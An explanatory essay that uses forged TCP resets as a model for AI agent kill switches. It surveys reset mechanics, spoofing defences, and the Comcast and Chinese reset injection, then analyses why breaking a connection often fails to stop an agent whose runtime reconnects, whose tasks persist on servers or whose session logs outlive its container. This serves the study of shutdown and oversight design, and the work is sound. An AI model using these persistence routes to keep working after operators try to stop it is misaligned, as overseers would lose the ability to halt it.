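# Forged TCP resets as a model for AI agent kill switches

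## How connections end and how AI agents use them

A forged TCP reset is a message that ends a connection between two computers. A third computer sends it, labelled as though it came from one of the two. TCP (Transmission Control Protocol) carries much of the internet's traffic, and its basic design gives the two computers no way to check who sent a reset, so anyone who can produce a plausible one can end the connection almost at once.

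An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act, for instance by running programs, reading files or placing orders. The model and the services it acts on are often on different machines and communicate over TCP connections. A forged reset is an attractive model for stopping an agent because a third party on the network can use it to end a connection quickly, without the cooperation of the party it cuts off. But it ends only one connection, and an agent's work may depend on several or, at a given moment, on none. The reset is also unsigned, so the receiver cannot verify who sent it. Network engineers have written a great deal about forged resets, and AI researchers a growing amount about shutting agents down, but nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the two.

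### What a TCP connection is

*Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (Eddy, 2022) combines the 1981 design and four decades of corrections into a single standard. TCP runs over a network that carries separate packets, which can go missing, arrive twice or arrive out of order. The TCP software at each end numbers the data and resends whatever the other end has not acknowledged, so that the program using it receives an unbroken stream of bytes.

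Each end of a connection has an internet address, which identifies the machine, and a port number between 0 and 65,535, which identifies a program or a conversation on that machine. The two address-and-port pairs together identify the connection. A laptop with two connections to the same web server uses a different port on its end for each, which keeps their data separate. Addresses and ports are normally sent unencrypted, even when the two ends encrypt their data.

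Every byte of data also has a sequence number. The numbers are 32 bits long, so they run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then start again from 0. Each end chooses its own starting number, and the two exchange them in a three-message handshake when the connection opens. From then on each end keeps track of the next number it expects and of its receive window, the amount of further data it is willing to take. Write *n* for the next number expected, *w* for the window and *s* for the number on an incoming packet. The packet is acceptable if

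*n* ≤ *s* < *n* + *w*

An end that expects byte 5,000 and has a window of 10,000 accepts packets with sequence numbers from 5,000 to 14,999. It also accepts packets that start before the window and run into it. It discards the rest as stale duplicates or injected data. In the basic design, this is the only test a reset has to pass, which is why a stranger's reset can work.

### The orderly close and the reset

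Normally, a program closes the connection when it has finished sending, and TCP sends a FIN, which means that no more data will come from that side. The other side acknowledges the FIN but can keep sending, because the two directions close separately. When it has finished, it sends its own FIN. TCP delivers all earlier data before the FIN, and resends the FIN until it is acknowledged. The side that closed first then keeps its record of the connection for another four minutes, the time given in the standard, in case a late packet arrives.

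A reset (RST) skips the normal closing exchange. The receiving end checks the sequence number, discards its record of the connection and notifies the program using it that the connection is gone. It sends nothing back, and undelivered data may be lost.

Resets have a legitimate use. If a computer crashes in the middle of a connection and restarts, it has no record of that connection. The other end has not detected the crash and sends more data. The restarted computer replies with a reset, the other end drops the dead connection, and the two can immediately open a new one. A reset doesn't prevent them from reconnecting, even if a third party forged it.

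TCP only has to tell the receiving program whether the connection closed normally or broke off. Eddy mentions a suggestion that a reset could carry data explaining its cause, but adds that no standard for such data exists. TLS, the encryption that secures most websites, does not prevent forged resets. It protects the content of a connection but not the TCP header, which contains the mark that makes a packet a reset. Other methods do protect the header, but ordinary web connections do not rely on them.

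### Where a third party can stand

How easily an outsider can interfere depends on where it is.

An off-path party can send packets to either end of a connection but cannot see the traffic, so it has to guess details such as a sequence number that falls inside the window.

An on-path party, such as a monitoring device that receives a copy of all the traffic on a link, can see the packets and add its own. It can read the numbers that an off-path party has to guess, but it cannot remove packets, so its forged message has to arrive before the real ones. Richardson and Hoyland (2022) point out that such a party may be able to do this by injecting packets faster than the two real ends send theirs.

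An in-path party, such as a firewall or gateway, can see, add and block packets because the traffic has to go through it. It doesn't strictly need forged resets, since it can stop forwarding packets. But a reset signals immediately that the connection is over, while after a silent block the sender keeps resending unacknowledged data until a timer runs out, because TCP has no built-in check that the other end is still there.

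Security writers use "on-path" and "off-path" inconsistently. Richardson and Hoyland call a party that can block traffic "on-path" and class one that can see and add traffic as "off-path". A later version of their proposal, *A taxonomy of eavesdropping attacks* (Richardson and Hoyland, 2024), lapsed in 2025 without becoming a standard.

### An agent and its connections

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, works. Other agents share the same basic loop. The model runs on a remote server. The agent runtime (Bolin's word is "harness") is ordinary software, in this case running on the user's own machine. It sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model streams back either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the runtime to do something. The runtime carries out the call,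 adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model produces its answer.

Suppose a small firm uses an agent like this to pay its suppliers. The runtime is on the office computer where the bookkeeper types, so the two need no network connection between them. The agent has two outside tools, a document store that holds the invoices and a payment service. The runtime calls both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools and data. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month.

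| Connection | Its two ends | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model connection | Runtime and model server | The history so far and a credential; then the model's output |
| Invoice connection | Runtime and document store | A request for invoices; then the invoices |
| Payment connection | Runtime and payment service | An instruction to pay; then a confirmation |
| Bank connection | Payment service and the firm's bank | The transfer itself |

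The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay this month's bills. The runtime passes the request over the model connection, and the model returns a call to fetch the invoices. The runtime fetches them over the invoice connection, adds them to the history, and sends the history back to the model, which returns a call to make a payment. The runtime sends the instruction over the payment connection, and the payment service deals with the bank.

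The model has no connection to the invoices or the money. It produces text, and the runtime acts on it. There are exceptions. For example, Codex can use a web search that runs on OpenAI's servers, so the search traffic never passes through the user's machine. Neither the model nor the runtime is at either end of the bank connection, so unplugging the office computer would not affect it.

Breaking the connection to the model stops the agent's loop, but perhaps only briefly. Codex keeps its requests self-contained, so the runtime has everything it needs to open a new connection and try again. Codex also restricts the commands it runs on the user's machine, but Bolin notes that tools reached through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

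### Connections, sessions, tasks and permissions

In the payment example, "disconnecting" the agent could mean at least four things, with different effects.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which sets the rules for using MCP over the web, makes each message from the runtime a separate request and ties a streamed reply to that request alone. If the stream closes early, the server must treat the request as cancelled and should stop work on it as soon as practical. The rules call the disconnect "unambiguous", but it identifies only the request, not who caused the disconnect. A payment service that loses the stream to a forged reset has the same evidence as one whose client closed it, and the rules' wording would require it to cancel in both cases. This last point is an inference from the two standards, neither of which discusses it.

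Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) also warns that a server may have finished the work before the cancellation signal arrives, and it lets servers ignore the signal for requests that cannot be cancelled. Even when the signal arrives in time, the protocol's official Ruby SDK does not forcibly stop a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to keep checking for cancellation.

A session is a series of exchanges that the parties treat as belonging together. Until 2026, MCP itself could have sessions. The runtime opened with a handshake, and the server could issue a session number that every later request carried. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session number, so there is no longer an MCP session to end. A server that needs to remember something between requests now returns an identifier, which the model passes back in later calls. Model Context Protocol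 (2026) gives the example of a shopping basket. The tool that creates the basket returns its number, and the model includes that number when it adds an item. Continuity then depends on the agent's history and the server's records, which a broken connection does not erase.

Some companies use "session" to mean the history of a run. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a session is an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. The log is separate from the runtime and from the machine where code runs, and a whole run can be rebuilt from it at any point. Anthropic contrasts this with an arrangement in which the run ended when its container, the isolated environment the agent was working in, did. The change improves reliability, but it also means that destroying the machine the agent was working on is no longer enough to stop the agent.

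A task is the work itself, and it can outlast everything described so far. *Tasks*, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers jobs that take minutes or hours. The server may immediately return a task number and keep working while the runtime periodically checks the task's status. If the runtime crashes or loses its connection, it can resume later with the same number. It can also ask the server to cancel the task, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and "is not obligated to stop the work". The 2026 revision also dropped the command for listing tasks, because without sessions there was no safe way to decide whose tasks to show. An operator who has lost the task numbers therefore cannot use MCP to find out what is still running.

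Withdrawing permission works differently, by making the service refuse requests. The runtime in the example presents a credential to the model server and would normally need another for the payment service. If the payment service revokes the runtime's credential, it will refuse every new instruction, no matter how many new connections the runtime opens. Revocation therefore remains effective after the runtime reconnects, while a reset does not. Revocation alone does not affect a payment that the service accepted a second earlier.

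### Kill switches

The term "kill switch" carries expectations from industry, where refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines kill switches, or emergency shutdown systems, as means for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. For AI, a switch could act at any of several levels, from the power supply to the network, and could be as narrow as cutting off one chip or as broad as cutting off a data centre.

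Stopping is not always safe, even in a factory. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Stopping the payment agent may cause trouble if it has sent an instruction but not yet recorded the result, though it may be harmless between two invoices.

Feldgoise and colleagues ask who owns a given mechanism and how anyone will verify that it worked. Those questions, together with the peculiarities of the forged reset, suggest four questions to ask about any method of stopping an agent.

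- How fast is it? A reset takes effect when it reaches the receiving end, with no reply to wait for.
- How complete is it? A reset ends one connection. In the example, the other three stay open, and the runtime can replace the one it lost.
- Who can trigger it? A refinery's shutdown system belongs to the refinery. A forged reset needs no ownership and no authority, only a suitable position on the network or, from off-path, a good enough guess.
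- Can the party cut off check who did it? With an ordinary TCP reset it cannot. This matters for the agent's next step as well as for later blame, because trying again is sensible after a network fault and wrong after an order to stop, and the runtime may have only a broken connection to go on.

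## 1981 to 2010: why TCP accepts a stranger's reset, and the repairs

The receiver of a TCP reset cannot check who sent it, because TCP's designers wrote the check on resets for a different purpose. *Transmission Control Protocol* (Postel, 1981) set out the original standard for DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. It is RFC 793 in the numbered series where internet engineers publish their standards. It gives this rule for resets on an open connection: "A reset is valid if its sequence number is in the window."

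That is the window test described earlier. A computer that has asked for a connection and is still waiting for an answer has no window to compare with, so it checks instead that the reset acknowledges its opening message, called a SYN.

In both cases the receiver checks that the reset fits the current state of the connection. Touch (2007), in *Defending TCP Against Spoofing Attacks*, writes that the test is meant to discard duplicates and resets left over from earlier connections. A packet delayed in the network for a while probably has an out-of-date number, so it fails the test. The test does not establish who sent the packet. Every packet names a source address, but the sending computer fills that in, and anyone with full control of a computer can make it write a false one.

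### What resets are for

TCP needs resets because the two ends of a connection can disagree about whether it exists. Eddy gives the general rule that a computer sends a reset when it receives a packet that apparently does not belong to the current connection. For example, if a computer receives a request for a port where no program is listening, it replies with a reset, so the caller finds out at once that no service is there.

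A delayed copy of an old SYN can make a server answer a connection request that the client is no longer making. The client sees that the answer acknowledges the wrong number and sends a reset to correct the mistake. TCP should also send a reset when a program closes a connection without reading all the data it received, so that the other end knows data was lost.

The crashed computer described earlier helps to explain why the check is so easy to pass. The computer needs an acceptable sequence number for its reset and copies one from the packet it is answering, because each packet on an open connection includes the number its sender expects next. A computer that has lost all record of a connection can therefore still produce a valid reset if it has received a recent packet from the other end, and so can anyone else with a copy of that packet.

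### What an outsider has to guess

An off-path party has no such copy. It must work out both addresses, both port numbers and a sequence number inside the window before the connection closes. Touch considers this reasonable protection for most connections. A server's address and port are public, but the client's are usually hard to predict, and so is the range of valid sequence numbers. *Improving TCP's Robustness to Blind In-Window Attacks* (Ramaiah, Stewart and Dalal, 2010) points out that a web connection lasting only a few packets may be over before an attacker can send enough guesses.

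Connections between internet routers have much less of this protection. Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and they do it over long-lived TCP connections. Outsiders often know or can infer both routers' addresses. The protocol fixes one port, and some operators also fix and advertise the other to help with firewall configuration. Otherwise, there are only about 65,000 possibilities for the second port. A slide from OpenBSD's *TCP Reset Spoofing* names the main target as long-lived connections on machines with few connections and predictable ports, and gives Cisco routers as an example.

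A broken connection also does more harm to BGP than to most programs, because BGP treats the connection as evidence that the neighbouring router is reachable. When it breaks, some routers discard every route they learned from that neighbour and then have to rebuild their tables. A single forged reset may therefore affect paths across the internet, far beyond the two machines it was aimed at.

Touch mentions that programs could instead be made resilient to resets, so that they lose only the time and traffic needed to reconnect. An agent runtime like Codex's, which can reconnect and retry, already has much of that resilience. This helps it withstand an attacker's resets, but also makes a reset less effective as a kill switch. A reset's effect depends largely on how the receiving program handles a lost connection, and BGP and an agent runtime are near opposite extremes.

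### Watson's arithmetic

Engineers had known since at least 1998 that forged resets could break BGP connections, but many thought the sequence number made a blind attack impractical. According to Touch, an analysis presented to North American network operators in 2003 still assumed that an attacker would have to try all 2³² (about 4.29 billion) possible sequence numbers.

Paul Watson corrected this in *Slipping in the Window*, presented at the CanSecWest security conference in 2004. The receiver accepts any number in its window, so a guess only has to land somewhere inside it. With a window of 65,535, a common default at the time, the number of separate possibilities is

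4,294,967,296 ÷ 65,535 ≈ 65,500

On average, an attacker would succeed about halfway through. Ramaiah and colleagues give the mean number of tries as 2³¹ divided by the window, or about 32,768 here. Under the older assumption, it was about 2.1 billion.

The calculation assumes the attacker knows the addresses and ports, which Ramaiah and colleagues say will rarely be true in practice. If the client picks its port at random from the 16,384 in Touch's example, the number of combinations goes back up to about 1.07 billion. Watson's result was therefore alarming for routers with predictable ports, but much less so for web browsers.

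Larger windows make guessing easier. Touch gives figures for the buffer sizes of commercial routers at the time, and for a fast connection with a window to match:

| Receive window | Possibilities to cover |
|---|---|
| 4 KB (modest router) | about 1,070,000 |
| 32 KB (medium router) | about 134,000 |
| 128 KB (large router) | about 33,600 |
| 12.5 MB (1 gigabit per second, 100 ms round trip) | about 344 |

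Windows grow with network speed because a sender can have at most one window of data in transit. To keep a connection with ten times the capacity full, the receiver needs a window ten times as large, so an attacker needs only a tenth as many guesses to land inside it. If the attacker's own connection is also ten times faster, it can send those guesses ten times as quickly. Touch concludes that exposure grows with the square of the bandwidth, so when both connections are ten times faster, the attack takes about a hundredth of the time. This holds only if operators enlarge the window, and many routers had buffers too small for that.

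The weakness in TCP that Watson exploited was already known. An advisory carried on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG, 2004) described such attacks as a well-known weakness that people had until recently believed unachievable in practice. It called the ability to reset a connection "a design feature of TCP". The major media, however, had painted a picture of doom and gloom, Andrews wrote in *Understanding TCP Reset Attacks, Part I*.

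### A shared password, 1998

By then router operators already had a partial remedy. *Protection of BGP Sessions via the TCP MD5 Signature Option* (Heffernan 1998, RFC 2385) described a way to authenticate every packet on a connection, and named resets as the "particular concern".

Before the connection opens, the operators of the two routers agree on a password and enter it at both ends. For each packet, the sender runs the addresses, the main TCP header, the data and the password through MD5, a function that turns any input into a 16-byte digest. It attaches the digest to the packet but never sends the password. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the password and, if the digests differ, drops the packet without replying. The header contains the flag that marks a packet as a reset, so a forger cannot turn an ordinary packet into a reset without invalidating the digest.

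A matching digest proves to the receiver that the packet came from someone who knows the password. An outside investigator cannot check the digest without the password, and even with it could not tell which end made the digest, since both ends can calculate the same one. A digital signature made with a private key that only one party holds would show which end made it, but the MD5 option, though called a "signature" option, has no such key.

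The option also doesn't provide for an authorised third party. If a firewall has a good reason to end the connection but doesn't know the password, the router ignores its reset just as it would ignore an attacker's. Touch says that intermediaries which alter packet headers produce traffic equivalent to a forgery, and that anti-forgery measures should therefore block it. This is a serious limitation in a model for a kill switch, because the repair that lets the two ends recognise each other also prevents outsiders from stopping the connection, even if they have the authority to do so.

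Heffernan acknowledged that researchers had already found problems in MD5, and he called the mechanism "weak but currently practiced". He kept MD5 because operators were already using the option and its format had no field for naming a different algorithm. The original designers had left that field out to save a byte. TCP allows only 40 bytes for options, and in his example the opening packet of a connection used all 40.

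Passwords also make work for people, who have to choose one for each pair of routers, pass it on safely and change it at both ends together. Two companies that have agreed to connect their networks can manage this. Touch thought it unworkable for public web servers, whose many clients need to connect quickly and without outside help. In 2007 he described the option as widely deployed in internet routers but considered undeployable for widespread use.

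### An exact match and a challenge, 2010

RFC 5961, by Ramaiah and colleagues, needs no password. Under it, TCP accepts a reset only if the reset carries one exact sequence number, rather than any number in the window.

In the earlier example, a computer expects byte 5,000 and has a window of 10,000. Under the 1981 rule, a reset with any number from 5,000 to 14,999 ends the connection, while under the stricter test only 5,000 does. If the number is between 5,001 and 14,999, the computer drops the reset and sends a challenge, which is an ordinary acknowledgment with 5,000 as the next byte expected. It silently discards resets with numbers outside the window.

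The challenge goes to the real computer at the other end. If that computer has closed the connection or restarted, it has no record of the connection and replies with a second reset, copying the number 5,000 from the challenge. That reset matches exactly, so the connection closes. If the computer still has the connection open, it treats the challenge as a duplicate acknowledgment and keeps the connection open. A blind forger doesn't receive the challenge, so it again needs about 2.1 billion tries on average, whatever the window size.

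An exact match proves that the sender knew the next expected sequence number or made a very lucky guess. The real other end knows that number, but anyone on the path can read it from the traffic. An on-path forger only has to use it before more data makes it out of date. Ramaiah and colleagues state that their changes "do NOT protect" against on-path attacks.

A forged SYN inside the window could also end a connection under the old rules. The revised rules require the receiver to answer it with a challenge instead. Forged data was harder to inject, and the defence against it is optional. The revised rules do not prevent attacks through ICMP, the separate protocol routers use to report network errors. A forged error report can also break a connection, sometimes after less checking than a reset would receive.

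The stricter test occasionally interferes with a genuine reset. If a reset overtakes delayed data, its sequence number will be ahead of the one the receiver expects, and the two computers will need at least one more exchange to close the connection. A firewall between them that uses the old rule may delete its own record of the connection when the first reset passes through and then block the challenge as unrecognised traffic, leaving the connection open on the receiver's side after the other computer has dropped it.

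Touch, writing about an earlier draft, had two reservations. The change complicates TCP's control logic, which a digest leaves alone, and it makes some resets trigger a reply, contrary to accepted practice. The change's great practical advantage was that an operator could get some protection by installing it on one machine, without anyone else's cooperation. Full protection required the change at both ends, because a forger could target whichever end lacked it.

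To prevent floods of challenges, Ramaiah and colleagues suggested limiting them, for example to ten in any five seconds. Later research found that some defences against blind forgery leaked information that could help an outsider guess.

### Hard to guess and authenticated

Touch describes the various checks as forms of "cookie", a value with no meaning of its own that a receiver uses to validate a packet. Sequence numbers, port numbers and MD5 digests can all serve this purpose. A forger could in principle guess any of them, but longer values are harder to guess. On a single try, a blind forger has about a 1 in 4.29 billion chance of guessing an exact sequence number and a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance, or roughly 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, of guessing a 16-byte digest.

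But the value's length matters less than whether a forger can learn it by watching traffic. Someone who sees one packet of a connection knows its ports and approximate sequence numbers. Seeing a thousand packets with digests does not reveal the digest a forged reset would need, because each digest depends on its own packet's contents and on a password that is never sent over the network. This assumes the algorithm is sound, which was already in doubt for MD5.

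Whether a sequence number is hard to guess depends on where the attacker is. The exact-match test may be adequate against a distant attacker who can't see the traffic, but it does nothing against the company that runs the cable, which can read the number from passing packets. Authentication protects against both, provided that the key stays secret and the receiver refuses packets without a valid digest.

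### The TCP Authentication Option, 2010

*The TCP Authentication Option* (Touch, Mankin and Bonica, 2010; RFC 5925) replaced the MD5 option with a stronger version of the same idea, usually called TCP-AO.

TCP-AO lets operators choose the algorithm. They give both ends a master key, which each end combines with the two addresses, the two ports and the starting sequence numbers to calculate separate keys for protecting each connection's packets. If someone records a valid reset today and replays it during tomorrow's connection between the same two routers, it fails, because the starting numbers and therefore the keys will almost certainly be different.

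An attacker could also replay an old packet within the same connection once the sequence numbers repeat. They start again after about 4.29 billion bytes, which takes only 34 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, according to Eddy. To prevent this, TCP-AO has both ends count how often the numbers have started again and include that count when calculating each packet's authentication code.

Changing keys is easier too. Each packet carries a short label for the key it uses, so an operator can install a new key, for example after an employee leaves, and move to it without losing packets. The MD5 option had no label, so during a change the receiver either lost some packets or had to try several keys on each packet.

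As with the MD5 option, a valid packet proves to the other end that the sender had the key, and the evidence has the same limits for everyone else. The two ends have to agree on the keys outside TCP, because the opening packets have too little room for a negotiation. They don't negotiate whether to use the option either, so someone has to configure the receiver to require it for a connection. A forger then gains nothing by leaving the digest off, but the recommended starting configuration accepts connections for which no key has been set.

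Address translation also interferes with TCP-AO. Many homes and offices put several computers behind one public address, and a device at the edge of the network rewrites the addresses and ports on passing packets. TCP-AO includes those fields in its calculation, so the rewriting invalidates the result. Touch and colleagues suggest wrapping the protected packets inside others or using IPsec, a security system that works below TCP and can authenticate whole packets. IPsec needs keys or certificates that both sides trust, and Touch found that it was rarely used except between parties that already had a relationship.

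### The restarted machine that has lost its keys

Authentication brings back the problem that resets were meant to solve. Suppose routers A and B have a connection protected by TCP-AO, and A loses power. When A restarts, it no longer has the connection's starting sequence numbers, so it cannot recalculate the keys, even if the master key is still in its configuration. When B sends more data, A replies with the usual reset but cannot authenticate it, so B discards the reset as a possible forgery.

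B is then left with a dead connection. Eddy's standard recommends that a computer resend unacknowledged data for at least 100 seconds before giving up. If B has nothing to send, it might never detect the problem. Heffernan had noted the same difficulty with the MD5 option in 1998. Resets help BGP recover quickly when a router crashes, but routers using the option ignore them.

Touch and colleagues reject letting B accept unauthenticated resets from machines that appear to have restarted, because an attacker could send one too, and the main vulnerability would be back. They recommend keepalives instead, periodic checks that the other end is still there. If the checks go unanswered, B closes the connection after a limited time. Because dropped connections badly disrupt BGP, they also recommend graceful restart, an extension that reduces the disruption. Where that isn't available, they recommend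 that both routers save the connection's keys in storage that survives a restart.

The same choice arises for any stop signal. A receiver that accepts unauthenticated stops can be stopped by a machine that has lost all its state, but also by a stranger. Requiring a key shuts out the stranger, but also a legitimate sender that has lost its key, which may happen in the kind of emergency that calls for a stop. A keepalive avoids this choice because the receiver stops when expected messages don't arrive, so the failed machine doesn't have to send anything. It is slower than a reset, and an attacker who can block traffic can still trigger it.

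### The current standard

Eddy's 2022 standard, RFC 9293, still contains the 1981 rule almost word for word. It also includes the exact-match test and the challenge, but only as an optional measure that gives no cryptographic protection. A computer can therefore follow the current standard and still accept a reset with any sequence number in the window.

TCP-AO has replaced the older keyed option, TCP MD5. Eddy describes the MD5 option as flawed and deprecated, and TCP-AO as the available method for authenticating TCP packets, including their headers. He names IPsec as the only effective method for full protection that includes secrecy. Touch and colleagues require any system that supports the MD5 option to support TCP-AO too, but they allow routers to use MD5 when the other end supports nothing better.

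None of these standards records how many machines use each repair. The clearest evidence is for the MD5 option, which operators were already using in 1998 and which Touch found widely deployed in routers in 2007, but this evidence is too old to show how common the option is now. For the exact-match test and TCP-AO, the standards specify only what implementers should do, and actual implementations may be quite different.

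The keyed options probably matter little for the payment agent described earlier. It would normally reach a model server and a payment service over the public web, where client and server share no TCP key, and the office computer may well be behind an address translator. A distant stranger would still have trouble ending one of these connections, but the repairs ordinarily used on them would not stop a company that carries or monitors the traffic from sending a convincing reset.

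## 2006 to 2025: network operators ending other people's connections

For about twenty years, network operators have used forged resets to end connections they carry. In 2006 Richard Clayton and two colleagues described how China's national filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, used them to end connections that carried forbidden material. In 2007 customers of Comcast, the second-largest broadband provider in the United States, found that the company was ending their file-sharing connections in the same way. Both operators were well placed on the network to do this and did not need the cooperation of either end. A reset works only if the receiving machine obeys it, which ordinary TCP software does.

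### Ending a connection from a copy of the traffic

*Detecting Forged TCP Reset Packets* (Weaver, Sommer and Paxson, 2009) compares two kinds of device that an operator can use to end connections. An in-path device can stop forwarding packets, but all the traffic passes through it, so it can slow the network down, or cut it off if it fails. Many operators therefore prefer an on-path device, which works on a copy of the traffic, for instance from a splitter on an optical cable. If it breaks or falls behind, customers' packets still get through.

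An on-path device cannot remove packets, so it has to make the two ends close the connection themselves. Forged resets suit this better than forged FINs because a FIN closes only one direction, while a reset ends the connection if either end accepts it.

Suppose such a device monitors the cable between the office computer and the payment service in the earlier example. Packets take 40 milliseconds to travel from one to the other and pass the splitter after 10. The operator wants to cut the connection just as a payment instruction passes, and the device needs 5 milliseconds to react.

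| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The office computer sends the payment instruction |
| 10 ms | The instruction passes the splitter and the device receives a copy |
| 15 ms | The device sends a forged reset to each end |
| 25 ms | The office computer receives its reset and stops sending |
| 40 ms | The payment service receives the instruction |
| 45 ms | The payment service receives its reset |

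The reset closes the connection in less than a twentieth of a second, but the payment instruction arrives first because it has a 5-millisecond lead and the reset travels no faster. If the service's software has not yet read the instruction, the reset may still destroy it. Otherwise the payment can go ahead, and the service has no connection left to confirm it on.

The delay can also make the reset fail. If the office computer sends more data within 5 milliseconds of the instruction, that data passes the splitter before the device sends its reset. The reset's sequence number is then out of date, so most receivers will ignore the reset. Many devices therefore send several resets. Data that the office computer sends between 5 and 25 milliseconds after the instruction will reach the payment service after the service has dropped the connection.

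### China

Two machines can reconnect after a reset. Clayton and colleagues found that once the Chinese system had ended a connection between two machines, it sent a reset to each new connection that the pair opened. The block lasted only as long as the system kept watching for new connections and sending resets.

Weaver and colleagues cite the journalist James Fallows, who argued in 2008 that the filtering did not have to be technically perfect, as long as it made foreign information enough of a nuisance to reach that people would prefer what was available inside China. A censor can therefore tolerate a few connections getting through, but an operator trying to stop one particular agent may not be able to tolerate any.

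### Comcast

BitTorrent is a system for sharing large files. Each user's computer downloads pieces of a file from other users and uploads pieces to them over TCP connections. In 2007 Comcast subscribers noticed problems with it, and a company spokesman denied blocking any application. That October the Associated Press (AP) reported, based on tests around the country, that Comcast was ending uploads with resets that appeared to come from the other user's computer.

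A month later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published tests that compared traffic records from both ends of a connection. The records showed resets arriving that the other end had not sent, which neither end could have established alone. The comparison showed that a machine between the two ends had forged the resets, but not whose machine it was. EFF described it as "almost certainly Comcast's".

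The campaign group Free Press complained to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) describes how Comcast's account changed. After the AP and EFF tests, the company admitted sending resets but said it did so only when the network was congested. Robert Topolski, a customer, had found that resets ended about 40% of his BitTorrent uploads at any time of day. In July 2008 Comcast conceded that its system acted regardless of congestion or time of day.

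Comcast argued that a small number of users generated a disproportionate share of traffic, that every provider has to manage its network somehow, and that it was only delaying uploads. It had some evidence for the last claim. By its own figures, it interfered with about 10% of peer-to-peer uploads (those sent directly between users), and 20% of the uploads it ended could not restart within a minute, so presumably the other 80% could.

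The FCC rejected Comcast's distinction between delaying traffic and blocking it. It quoted Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, who pointed out that the traffic never flows again unless the user's software starts a new connection. By Comcast's reasoning, he said, a telephone company that cut off calls would only be delaying them, since the caller could redial. Comcast did block the connections, but it often only delayed the uploads, because the software at the two ends kept retrying. A reset used against an AI agent would be limited in the same way, because it would end a connection without ending the agent's task.

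The FCC was willing to assume that easing congestion was important enough to justify interference, but it found the resets poorly suited to that purpose. They could affect a customer who used very little capacity, simply for using BitTorrent, but not a heavy user of another program. Some of the equipment was several routers away from customers and covered more than the congested neighbourhoods. The FCC thought charging for heavy use, slowing down the heaviest users or working with the software's makers would have been better targeted.

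Critics also objected to the impersonation. Several experts told the FCC that forging resets violated internet standards, because the computer at each end relies on a reset coming from the other. EFF compared Comcast to a telephone operator who interrupts a call and imitates each speaker to tell the other that the call is over. The forged reset was the same message the other user's computer would send, so customers could not tell whether that computer or Comcast had ended the connection.

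Comcast's failure to disclose the practice made this worse. The FCC expected many customers to blame the application, which would put its makers at a disadvantage. Peha said that users of Lotus Notes, an office email program, had reportedly blamed their own equipment for similar trouble, so the system may also have disrupted traffic it was not meant to target. The order also cites Fallows on China, where users could not tell whether their own computer, the local provider or the firewall had caused a connection to fail. A Chinese software engineer told him that this unpredictability made the firewall more effective. A censor can therefore benefit when nobody can check who ended a connection, whereas someone shutting down an agent for a legitimate reason would usually want others to be able to check.

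The FCC voted three to two in August 2008 to make Comcast disclose what it had been doing and stop by the end of the year. It imposed no fine, and Comcast pointed out that it had already set itself that deadline. Robert McDowell, a dissenting commissioner quoted by Dow Jones, said the FCC did "not know what Comcast did and did not do" and was relying on data from a handful of consumers. Comcast had admitted the practice by then, so his objection applies better to how widely it was used. Estimates of the share of uploads affected ran as high as 75% in some communities, compared with Comcast's figure of 10%.

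A federal appeals court threw out the order in April 2010. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Tatel (2010) wrote for the court that the FCC had not shown any legal authority over how an internet provider manages its network. The court did not address Comcast's objections to the FCC's procedure and reasoning, so it never decided whether a provider may forge resets. By then, Comcast had complied with the order.

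### Looking for forgeries in real traffic

Weaver and colleagues tested how well an observer who only watches traffic can detect forged resets. They ran a detector on traffic from four networks in early 2008. It ran at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley from January to May, on almost all TCP traffic, while they were still improving it. It monitored for 19 hours at the University of California, Berkeley, covering 40% of the traffic crossing the campus border, including 30.2 million properly established connections. The other two networks provided a day of traffic from Columbia University's computer science department and five hours from George Mason University.

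Resets alone are not suspicious. An earlier study at the University of Calgary had found that about 15% of TCP connections ended in one after data had flowed, often because web browsers and servers use resets as a quick way to hang up. The detector therefore looked for the traces of a device losing a race:

- a reset that is already out of date, because more data passed while the device was preparing it
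- data that arrives after a reset, although a computer that has really reset a connection sends no more data on it
- a quick series of resets with rising sequence numbers that run ahead of the data, which a device may send to allow for data it has not yet seen.

Three weaker signs, such as a reset immediately after the message that opens a connection, only marked traffic for further inspection. Weaver and colleagues set the detector to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some forgeries.

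They then compared the alerts by hand to find fingerprints, which are peculiarities that recurred in resets from one kind of device. Of 193 Comcast addresses that triggered alerts, 174 had at least one connection with a pair of resets whose sequence numbers were exactly 12,503 apart. Comcast had reportedly bought its equipment from Sandvine, whose chief technology officer told the researchers that the interval was a known bug. The manufacturer could therefore remove the study's best fingerprint by fixing the bug.

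A fingerprint identifies a device's make, not its owner. The researchers found the same one at Cox, another American provider, and at a Korean provider they could not name. They linked the resets to Comcast through the names registered for its customers' IP addresses, and Comcast had admitted the practice.

The results count the internet addresses that triggered at least one alert:

| Explanation | ICSI | UC Berkeley | Columbia | George Mason |
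|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged, device identified | 275 | 450 | 64 | 4 |
| Possibly forged | 253 | 4,180 | 12 | 0 |
| Not forged, cause identified | 257 | 355 | 47 | 2 |
| Probably not forged | 214 | 814 | 64 | 6 |
| Unknown | 210 | 588 | 28 | 8 |
| Total | 1,209 | 6,387 | 215 | 20 |

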